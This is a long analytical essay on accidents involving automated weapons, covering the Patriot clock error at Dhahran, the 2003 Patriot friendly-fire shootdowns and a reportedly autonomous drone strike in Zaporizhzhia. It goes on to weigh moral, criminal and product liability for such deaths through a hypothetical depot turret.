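Soldiers died at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a weapon did not fire, even though no part had broken. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks there. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, and no Patriot missile was launched to stop it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, investigated, and its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the problem to how the battery's software kept time.

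A Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that could be a Scud, the software predicts where the object will be next and examines only the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object appears there, the software treats it as a confirmed Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the software finds nothing and cannot track the missile.

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted whole tenths of a second, so after an hour it had reached 36,000. To convert this count into seconds, the software multiplied it by one tenth, which the computer could not store exactly.

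Computers store fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. One tenth is 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/512 + …, and the series never ends, just as the decimal for one third never ends. The Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, so the computer had to cut the series short. GAO does not give the stored value, but its figures match a series cut off after 23 binary places, which comes to about 0.0999999046. Each tick was therefore too short by about 0.0000000954 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the total error was

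3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift from the target:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives the speed as roughly 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last distance about 575 metres. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. Army officials told GAO that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent, which takes about 20 hours. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours.

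GAO's explanation leaves out a step. A clock that is slow by one part in a million hardly changes the measured interval between two radar detections if the software converts both times the same way. Presumably different parts of the program converted them differently, so the errors did not cancel.

On 11 February, two weeks before the Scud attack on Dhahran, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, a simple calculation would have shown that the system would stop tracking Scuds after about 20 hours. GAO found that officials never did this calculation because they assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on again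 would have reset the clock in no more than 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The fault lay in the Patriot's design, which assumed conditions that no longer applied. Engineers had designed the system for Europe, where it would shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound and stay in one place for only a few hours. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in place for days and faced missiles that flew at five times the speed of sound. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that the code departed from its design.

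This strongly supports the view that the weapon did only what people had programmed it to do. But it is also a problem for Floridi and colleagues, who argue that, hardware aside, one copy of a program cannot be less reliable than another. After 100 hours, Alpha Battery's copy could not track a Scud, though its hardware was sound, nobody had edited the program, and a freshly restarted identical copy could. From the crew's point of view, the software had worn out and a restart would have repaired it.

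A defender of the thesis that an automated weapon only does what it was programmed to do could reply that the clock's count is one of the program's inputs, and that any copy with the same count would make the same error. The two copies would then differ in their current state but not in their instructions. The thesis holds on this reading, but it is of little use to a crew that needs to know whether its own battery will work tonight.

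The third group can point out that this error was very different from a classifier's mistake. GAO's auditors checked the Army's explanation against the machine instructions that caused the error, and a programmer could have found it before the war by reading the same instructions. The depot turret's mistake about walking sticks could not have been found by reading its code. Still, nobody found the clock error in time by reading the code, which helps only if the reader has the right question in mind.

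Better software would have allowed the battery to fire, but that might not have saved the people in the barracks, because the missiles could still have missed.

### Allied aircraft mistaken for missiles, 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake and fired at the wrong targets. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They were not assigned to shoot down aircraft, so a battery would fire at an allied aircraft only if it misidentified the aircraft as a missile.

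Air-defence batteries twice misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles and shot them down. Late on 22 March 2003, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. In the other incident, Nathan White was killed in his F/A-18 on the way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board says one aircraft was misclassified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was taken for the anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been taken for the ballistic missile. The board's public summary does not explain how a fighter was mistaken for a ballistic missile.

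Much more is known about the Tornado. According to a UK Ministry of Defence summary, the battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft is supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

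The Tornado's crew probably did not know anything was wrong. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in the aircraft's IFF equipment, which had seemed to be working normally. The Patriot also used a missing IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the lack of a reply both removed a check that could have saved the aircraft and made it look more like an enemy.

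The British board of inquiry also criticised the other criteria. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The board thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. According to the minister's statement in Hansard (2004), the official record of the British Parliament, the immediate cause was that the battery, "in following its self-defence rules of engagement", misidentified the aircraft, but no single cause was to blame.

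Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors, including the crew's training, the IFF procedures and the routing of aircraft. Another was the missile battery's "autonomous" operation, which here meant that it was operating without its normal links to other units because parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, as FlightGlobal reported. The newly trained crew launched the missile themselves.

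The Tornado's case combines two of the depot incidents. The label was wrong, as it was for the old man with the walking stick, but it came from a written rule that the software applied correctly, as in the case of the surrendering raider. Anyone who had compared the criteria with the flight path of a Tornado coming in to land could have predicted the result. The battery's main fault was therefore in its specification or design, depending on which set the criteria. This favours the view that a weapon does what it was programmed to do, but it doesn't support the claim that only the designer is responsible, because the designers did not send the battery into the field without its communications equipment or break the Tornado's transponder.

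The Defense Science Board identified three broader problems. The IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but in this war friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered the nine ballistic missiles that the batteries faced. Real targets were therefore rare, which was also the problem behind the depot turret's false alarms, although the Patriot used written rules instead of a learned classifier.

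The Patriot's human operators did not prevent the Tornado from being shot down. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, has described it as having "automated operations" with a human override. But an override is only useful if the operators have some reason to doubt the software. These operators saw a symbol for a missile heading towards them, got no IFF reply, and lacked the communications that might have told them a Tornado was returning. An operator who had to approve each of the depot turret's shots would be in a similar position if he saw only a box labelled "person with rifle".

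A fair judgment of the automation would consider its record against missiles as well as these deaths. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. People also made mistakes. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American aircraft fired at a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy missile system.

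A later study of the Patriot by the think tank CNAS (2017) describes the causes of the two shootdowns as "a complex mix of human and machine failures". *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents like these. On this account, people made some of the important mistakes years before the accidents. It also examines the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain. The Navy first blamed the crew, but its own review later criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

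### A drone at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 2026

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. In August, The New York Times reported that the drone had been choosing its own target. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says experts believe these were the first people Russia has killed without a human in the loop.

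According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones. The reporters photographed a small Nvidia computer, a Jetson Orin, inside each. Both drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. ČT24, the Czech public news channel, reports that this drone survived in unexpectedly good condition. That is hard to reconcile with an explosion that killed three people, and the channel may have confused it with one of the other two.

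The evidence about the fatal drone's software comes from Ukrainian officials. They said its computer was not encrypted and contained pictures of the terrain, which would help the drone stay on course. Specialists who examined its code said it showed the kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. These claims may well be true, but Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the published accounts do not include the code.

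The claim that the drone chose its own target is an inference from this evidence. Without an antenna, the drone could not have received instructions by radio. But it could have hit a target without choosing it, because some drones in this war receive instructions through a fibre-optic cable, and a drone can also fly to a fixed point by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The strongest evidence for autonomous targeting is therefore the list of targets in the code. ČT24 reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, cautiously told the newspaper that this "would be" the first documented case of its kind.

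Even if the inference is correct, something could have gone wrong in the drone's choice of target, its guidance, or the order to attack.

There is no sign that the drone chose a target its makers would have considered wrong. Operators had sent it to a particular petrol station to find and hit an object there, most likely a group of propane tanks, according to Digital Trends. No account suggests that it mistook a person or a house for a tank, which makes this case quite different from the old man's.

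The drone's guidance seems to have failed. According to The Insider, the drone could not get around a building near the petrol station. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says that it crashed into a wall and exploded. The cause could have been a damaged part, a programming error or a learned component that did not recognise the wall. The published evidence is not enough to tell which.

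But better guidance might not have saved anyone. If the drone had avoided the building, it would have flown into propane tanks at a petrol station, and the explosion could have killed more people than the crash did. The danger to civilians seems to have come mainly from the decision to attack that place. If so, people introduced the main fault in the top layer, the purpose, when they chose the target area and the kinds of object to attack.

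The Zaporizhzhia drone failed by its users' standard because it missed, but a hit would probably have killed people too. Digital Trends' opening warning that AI can make mistakes therefore seems the wrong lesson here. In the other three accidents, nobody on the weapon's side wanted the victims to die. The people who ordered the Zaporizhzhia attack may have wanted to kill civilians, or may have wanted only to destroy fuel and not cared who was nearby. It is impossible to tell which from the wreckage.

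The case therefore favours the view that people are to blame, but not the usual version, in which the designer made an error. It offers little support to the third group, since there is no evidence that learned perception mislabelled anything. That could change if it turns out that the guidance failed because the system did not recognise the wall.

More cases may follow. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine's former defence minister said his country had tested similar systems in Crimea, with no reported deaths.

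In an earlier, often-cited case, a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, had been used in Libya and was programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not report a malfunction or establish that the drone had killed anyone, so later claims that a Kargu-2 malfunctioned there need other evidence.

### What the public record leaves out

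Four cases are enough to disprove a universal claim. At Lohatlha, a computerised gun killed people without a software fault, and at Dhahran, software failed to protect people even though no part had broken. But these cases cannot show how common each kind of fault is, because they are not a random sample. A government has more reason to explain an accident in public when it kills the government's own soldiers or an ally's, as the first three did. If an autonomous weapon kills a civilian in enemy territory, there may be no inquiry.

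Even the published inquiries are incomplete. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, and its public summary says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. The British Parliament's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* attributes the British investigators' delay in reporting on the Tornado partly to difficulty getting American technical data in a compatible format.

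Some evidence was never recorded because the Patriots used in 1991 had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to connect their portable ones for fear that this might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, and their data revealed the clock error. Without that data, the Army might have had no warning, and GAO would have had a harder time explaining why the battery never fired.

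The biggest gap concerns learned perception. The inquiries into the first three accidents describe mechanical parts and written rules, so they can't confirm or refute the claim that trained classifiers fail in ways nobody expects. For now, the evidence for that claim comes from experiments. The drone at Zaporizhzhia could test it if someone published the drone's parameters and camera images. Investigators could then run the same images through the same software to see whether it had recognised the wall. They could also change the images slightly, or retrain the software several times, to find out whether the mistake was peculiar to one drone model or likely in any system trained the same way.

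## Which people can be held responsible

Knowing whether a gun malfunctioned or followed its design does not settle who is to blame, because people use both descriptions to accuse and to excuse. After the old man's death, the depot's manager could say that the turret did what it was designed to do, meaning that its designers should be held responsible. The maker could say the same thing, meaning that the turret met the specification the buyer had signed and so nobody had done anything wrong.

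| Description | Used to accuse | Used to excuse |
|---|---|---|
| "It did what it was designed to do" | The designers chose the pictures, the labels and the threshold, so the error is theirs. | The gun met the specification that the buyer approved, so everyone did their job. |
| "It malfunctioned" | Somebody tested or maintained it badly. | Machines sometimes go wrong, so the death was an accident. |

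After the accident at Lohatlha, the inquiries blamed a mechanical error and found no negligence, but the engineer Richard Young thought it negligent to use such a gun without end-stops. That criticism is compatible with a part having broken. To decide whether anyone was negligent, an investigator has to find out what people knew or should have known about the danger, and whether they could have done anything about it.

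This section is about who deserves moral blame or criminal punishment. A company or a state may owe compensation even when no individual deserves either.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody can be blamed for what certain machines do. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Simpson and Müller (2016) write in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that he thought a gap arises when engineers build a machine to adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, because nobody can then fully predict what it will do.

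In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the idea to weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. He stipulates that the aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and that it has not made a targeting error. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be put on trial when the aircraft does it.

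1. An army may use a weapon only if there is normally somebody whom it is fair to hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for outcomes they could neither control nor predict.
3. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers and its commander can control or predict its choices.
4. So, beyond some degree of autonomy, it is unfair to hold the programmers or the commander responsible. (From 2 and 3.)
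5. Holding a machine responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, which would require it to suffer, and no machine in prospect can.
6. So it is wrong to use a weapon that is autonomous enough. (From 1, 4 and 5.)

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. If nobody answers for killing an enemy, he writes, we treat the enemy like vermin. He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to hold responsible.

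Sparrow considers the programmers first. They are responsible if they were negligent, but if they told the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, those who send it into battle take over the responsibility. And if the machine learns from experience, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander seems a better candidate, because an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison no longer holds once a weapon really chooses its own targets. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who can make choices that his commander does not control but is too young to be blamed for them.

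The remaining candidate is the machine itself. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats a robot's moral responsibility as a serious possibility, but a classifier that chooses among four labels could not plausibly be held responsible.

The depot turret is also a poor example of the weapon Sparrow fears. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the strength of his argument depends on how autonomous the machine is, and quotes a definition of *strong* autonomy as the capacity to act for reasons internal to the machine and in light of its own experience. The turret has no reasons of its own, and its parameters stopped changing before delivery. Its behaviour is unpredictable only in the sense that nobody had worked out how it would respond to a walking stick. Sparrow says that if a weapon's autonomy is no more than this, the comparison with artillery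 may be close enough, and the commander is responsible. In 2007 he put existing autonomous weapons in this category. By his own reasoning, then, whoever deployed the turret can be held responsible for the old man's death, or its designers can if they were negligent.

One of his worries does apply to the depot. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar signals into icons marked as friends or enemies, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if an icon is wrong. The depot's operator, who sees a box labelled "person with rifle", is in much the same position.

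Sparrow's later article, *Robots and Respect* (2016), concedes that the case for treating these weapons as evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but argues that it is still strong enough to support a ban.

### Bridges, drugs and tolerated failures

Simpson and Müller reject the gap even for machines much closer to Sparrow's aircraft. They agree that a child's act can leave nobody fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in England, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, no adult was to blame. But Joseph Kony, who abducted children and armed them to fight for the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the people they killed. Unlike the boys' parents, he gave children weapons and a task. Simpson and Müller argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous job to a person or machine that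 is not competent to do it.

They then ask how societies assign blame for ordinary engineering. Every structure or product has what they call a *tolerance level*, the reliability it ought to have given its cost, its value and the people it puts at risk. A bridge's tolerance level might require it to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If the driver of a 7-ton truck ignores the posted limit and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

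For some products, a single bad outcome is not enough to tell whether the tolerance level was met. Simpson and Müller give the example of mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. If one case in 1,000 patients is acceptable, somebody has to count cases across many patients. The company is still responsible for selling a product that it knows can cause serious harm, but in Simpson and Müller's view nobody is *blameworthy* for harm within the tolerance level.

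The depot turret is like the drug. Suppose the government accepted that the turret's classifier would mistake one unarmed person in a thousand for an armed one. If the actual rate is no higher than that, the maker and the army share responsibility for the old man's death, and perhaps nobody deserves blame. If the actual rate is four in a thousand, somebody built or tested the classifier badly.

This account is more useful than Sparrow's for a gun that exists now, but it depends on who sets the tolerance level. A careless government could make almost any death blameless by tolerating a high enough rate. Simpson and Müller recognise this, and say that the main moral question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. A patient who takes mefloquine gets protection from malaria in return for the risk, but the old man got no such benefit from the turret and never agreed to the risk. The guards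 were safer because they no longer had to stand at the fence. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the turret also shot fewer passers-by than nervous guards did, because then the old man would have been safer too.

A tolerance level for a turret must also state the conditions in which it holds. Simpson and Müller note that regulators license drugs by type and large structures one at a time. A turret seems to need both kinds of approval, since all forty guns use the same classifier but the fence and the visitors are different at every depot.

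*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws on Simpson and Müller to predict that the operator will be liable for some mistakes and a defence contractor for others. It also counts it as an advantage that fewer young soldiers would carry the guilt of killing. That is a real advantage for the nineteen-year-old who would otherwise have shot the old man. But it becomes more important to examine the people who made the decision in his place, because they made it months earlier in an office, with time to think.

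### What a criminal court would have to prove

Criminal responsibility is narrower. Suppose the depot is in a country at war and the old man was a civilian. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors must prove both a forbidden act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*).

Heller (2023), a professor of international law, distinguishes three guilty states of mind. A person who uses the turret in order to kill civilians has *direct intent*. Someone who switches it on knowing that a war crime is virtually certain to result acts with *knowledge*, and someone who knows only that a war crime could result acts with *recklessness*. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, but customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness. *War Torts*, a law-review article on autonomous weapons, concludes that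 if the law treats them as ordinary weapons, a person who deploys one is criminally liable only if she intended civilian harm, or foresaw that it was reasonably likely and deployed the weapon anyway.

An honest mistake rules out all three. If the commander sincerely believed that the turret would fire only at armed raiders, and the operator sincerely believed the label on his screen, neither committed a war crime. According to Heller, this is so even if the belief was grossly negligent. (In peacetime, ordinary national law would apply instead, and many countries do punish killing by gross negligence.)

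Prosecutors might have a better chance with the surrendering raider. It is unlawful to kill a fighter who has surrendered, and the turret's written rule makes it fire at anyone with a rifle who is inside the fence and does not retreat. Anyone who read that rule with surrender in mind would see, without needing an error rate, that the turret would kill a man who stopped and raised his hands. But nobody at the maker seems to have thought of surrender, and a person who never considered a danger did not knowingly accept it. A memo that raised the problem before delivery would change the case against whoever read it.

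*Command responsibility* covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by people under their effective control. Heller quotes Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which applies to military commanders who knew or "should have known" about the crimes, so negligence is enough. Civilian superiors, such as a manager at the turret's maker, must have known or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated the crimes. *Who's to Blame (Part 4)* (Scherer, 2016) quotes an older treaty, a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which covers superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach.

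Under command responsibility, a superior can be guilty only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake, a commander who never asked what the turret's classifier got wrong is not guilty under this doctrine, because there was no crime to prevent.

### Why Human Rights Watch expects no convictions

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concludes that usually nobody would be convicted if a fully autonomous weapon killed someone unlawfully. The weapon has no intentions, falls outside the jurisdiction of courts that try human beings, and cannot experience punishment. Its operator is directly responsible only if he deployed it intending to commit a crime, such as killing civilians. Even then, the operator and the programmers could blame each other, and prosecutors would struggle to prove whose instructions led to the attack.

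Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles to convicting the commander instead, if the law treats the weapon as her subordinate:

- The weapon cannot commit a crime, because it has no guilty state of mind.
- The commander may not know, or have reason to know, what it is about to do.
- She cannot punish it, and it may act too fast for her to stop it.
- She may lack effective control, for example when communications fail.

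Heller replies that nearly all scholars, whether they support or oppose these weapons, agree that command responsibility does not apply to machine subordinates. It applies to a commander and the people who operate the machine. This considerably weakens the list but not its conclusion, because an operator who made an honest mistake still committed no crime.

The second obstacle matters most in the depot case. Human Rights Watch says that a commander has reason to know of a danger once she receives information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Until then, she has no duty to investigate, so the weapon could repeat an unlawful act several times before anyone had a duty to stop it. Prosecutors would find this test harder to meet than one based only on the words "should have known", and a court's choice between the two could decide a case.

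Human Rights Watch also asks whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. The answer depends partly on whether the cause was a design error or a broken part. All forty turrets contain the mistake about the walking stick, so the first death is a warning about all of them. The sheared pin in turret seventeen is much weaker evidence about the other thirty-nine. If pins had sheared in ten of forty-eight guns, as they did in South Africa, the commander would have reason to suspect them all.

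Human Rights Watch excludes weapons with a human supervisor who can effectively review and veto each attack. The depot turret probably does not qualify, because its operator has ten seconds to review an attack while also watching seven other screens.

### Honest mistakes by soldiers

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes carry out unlawful killings for which no one can be convicted. He denies that this is a reason to ban them, because the same happens when soldiers make mistakes. A soldier commits no war crime if he attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly takes it for a tank, or kills a small child because he mistakes her stuffed animal for a grenade. The nineteen-year-old guard who shot the old man over his walking stick would escape conviction for the same reason.

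Such mistakes are common. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50 per cent in Afghanistan alone. He argues that the relevant question is whether autonomous weapons will make unpunishable mistakes more often than soldiers do.

Heller also thinks that the large number of people behind a weapon can make a conviction easier. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer who tested it may have known all about this weakness even if the officer who activated it did not, and Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This might not work, because one normally aids a crime that somebody else commits, and the officer has committed none. The programmer may also have known only that such a mistake was possible,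 which is recklessness at most. Still, the example shows that a programmer may know of a weapon's mistake in advance from tests, whereas no programmer has tested the soldier who mistakes a toy for a grenade.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that mistakes in war already go unpunished but doesn't accept that this is inevitable. She thinks the word "mistake" too often hides failures of a whole system, and she quotes the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how this happens. In their account, the analyst feels that the commander wanted a low estimate of casualties, the commander trusts the estimate, and each can believe that somebody else was at fault.

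Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Armies publish few statistics on soldiers' mistakes, a weapon's accuracy rate comes from a sample that may not resemble the next battle, and states have not agreed on an acceptable rate. People and machines mostly work together, so their errors are hard to separate. She cites, for example, a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. One source said staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, but its users had a task much like the depot operator's.

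According to Bo, the current rules on attacking civilians require direct intent. When she wrote, no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an automated weapon. She expects courts to move towards asking which risks people knew about and could foresee, and to consider failures to supervise as well as active attacks. Studies of accidents with automated aircraft suggest a danger in this change, because they found that people continued to blame the pilot as automation took over more of the flying. If failing to supervise becomes the usual charge, the depot's operator would be the easiest person to prosecute, even though other people decided how many screens he had to watch.

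In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers that how soldiers and machines compare is an empirical question, and that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon does at least as well as soldiers. He adds that no army can train soldiers for every situation either. The rejoinder does not return to accountability, so it does not answer Bo's point about failures of the whole system.

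Heller seems right about the first death. If the law excuses the guard for mistaking a stick for a rifle, it can hardly convict the turret's operator for the same mistake. But the comparison is less convincing for the people who made and sold the turret. Before selling the first gun, the maker had measured how often the classifier mistook unarmed people for armed ones, whereas nobody had measured this for the guard.

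### Whether somebody should have expected the stick

Because the maker knew its classifier's error rate, the mistake was *foreseeable in kind*, meaning that people could expect its general sort and rough frequency, though not the particular case. The defence that nobody expected the mistake is true only in the sense that nobody at the maker had thought of walking sticks.

The general danger is hard to deny. Suppose that twenty unarmed people a year wander inside the fence at each of the forty depots, or 4,000 in five years. At one error in a thousand, the turrets would mislabel four of them on average. If one in four mislabelled people fails to turn back and the operator does not notice, the expected number of deaths is one. The chance of at least one death in those five years is then 1 − (1 − 0.00025)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

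Knowing this does not by itself make anyone blameworthy. A general who posts thousands of sentries can be fairly sure that one of them will eventually shoot the wrong person, but few people would call him a criminal for posting them. Heller's definition of recklessness, taken literally, would cover anyone who used a weapon with a known error rate. Bo writes more carefully of risks that are both known and *unjustifiable*. Blaming somebody for the old man's death also requires showing that they could reasonably have reduced the danger and did not.

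That requirement also helps to decide how broadly to describe the "kind" of error. A useful description is that the classifier may mistake a long object in an unarmed person's hands for a rifle. Anyone who foresees that error can test for it by having volunteers walk past the gun with sticks, umbrellas, rakes and fishing rods. "The turret will make some mistake" is too broad, because it is true of every machine and suggests no precaution, while "the turret will shoot this man on this day" is too narrow for anyone to foresee.

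The maker could easily have foreseen that the weapon might mistake a stick for a rifle. Horowitz (2016), in an article on military robots, wrote that machines able to tell a person holding a rifle from one holding a stick "still seem to be on the horizon". Classifiers have improved a great deal since then, but this maker's product had to make that very distinction. The maker did not foresee the error because nobody tested for it, and a competent tester should have.

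Carelessly failing to run the test does not make the maker's engineers war criminals, because a war crime requires intent or knowledge. They are morally to blame if they had the time and authority to run it. If their managers refused them the time, the managers bear most of the blame.

The commander's responsibility depends on different facts. She should know who comes to her fence, that the fence has a gap, and how many screens her operator watches, but she need not understand parameters or penalties. She should also ask the maker what kinds of people and objects the tests included. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* would place responsibility higher still, with the generals and politicians who adopt autonomous weapons. That is reasonable for a decision to deploy guns that nobody has tested properly, but less so for the walking stick case, because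 a minister is unlikely to know what was in the training pictures.

### A published rate, a new place and an ignored warning

Suppose the maker had told the buyer about the error rate of one in a thousand. On Sparrow's view, responsibility then passes to the people who deploy the gun, but they should be responsible only for what the information let them foresee. The commander could no longer call a mistaken shooting a freak accident, and she would be to blame if she neglected an obvious precaution, such as mending the fence. She would still have no reason to suspect that walking sticks in particular would cause errors. If the maker had kept the rate secret, the maker would bear most of the blame, and the commander's main fault would be that she never asked about it.

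A published error rate gives less protection to a maker that knows the gun will be used somewhere unlike the test site. If the classifier often misidentifies walking sticks and many visitors to the depot carry them, the true error rate there can be many times the published figure. An engineer who knew both facts and said nothing would deserve serious blame, as would a commander who knew them and switched the turret on.

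Often nobody knows both how the weapon was tested and where it will be used. The maker knows that its pictures contain no walking sticks, but only the commander knows that pensioners walk past her fence. Similarly, before the Scud attack on Dhahran, Army officials knew that the Patriot's aim drifted with time, and the crew knew how long its battery had been running. At Lohatlha, according to Lekota, the manufacturer knew that a pin had failed on a similar gun abroad and never told South Africa. Each side can then honestly say that it could not have predicted the accident. A rule could narrow this practical responsibility gap by requiring makers to describe their test conditions and buyers to describe the site before delivery. Whoever withheld the description would be to blame.

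An earlier warning would change the case most. For example, three weeks before the old man's death, a turret at another depot might have labelled a woman's umbrella a rifle, and the operator might have pressed the stop button in time and reported the error to the maker and to the commander of all forty depots. Under Human Rights Watch's test, that report would probably be alarming enough to require an inquiry. Heller writes that an operator could hardly plead ignorance if he kept using a weapon he knew had acted unpredictably before. A commander who read the report and left the turrets on would have taken a known risk, which she could have avoided by requiring her operators to approve each shot until the maker had investigated.

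Even she might escape conviction under the Rome Statute, because one report of a misread umbrella does not make a death virtually certain. The case for recklessness would be much stronger, especially if she received a second and third report. It would be weaker if the reports had gone to an office that nobody had told to read them. Before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, for example, the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises. A prosecutor would have to identify someone who knew about those results, had the authority to act on them, and did nothing.

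## What makers and states owe for the harm

If the old man's widow wants compensation rather than a conviction, she can sue the maker over its product without finding such an official. A court can order a company to pay even if everyone who worked there was careful. A state can also owe reparation, and its liability seldom depends on what any one official knew.

### One defective gun or forty

American lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarised the rules on dangerous products. Not every state follows it. Under the Restatement, a product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. A product has a *design defect*, which affects the whole line, if a reasonable alternative design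 would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A maker can also be liable for inadequate warnings, for example if it knew that its tests had included no walking sticks and did not tell the buyer.

These categories resemble Floridi and colleagues' distinction between a token that dysfunctions and a type that misfunctions. In court, though, showing that all forty guns behaved alike does not clear the maker of liability. It only changes what the widow has to prove, from a manufacturing defect to a design defect.

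The sheared pin is a manufacturing defect if turret seventeen left the factory with softer steel than the drawings required. If pins fail in a fifth of the guns, as they did in South Africa, the defect is probably in the design. The maker owes nothing if the pin was sound at delivery and the depot never greased it.

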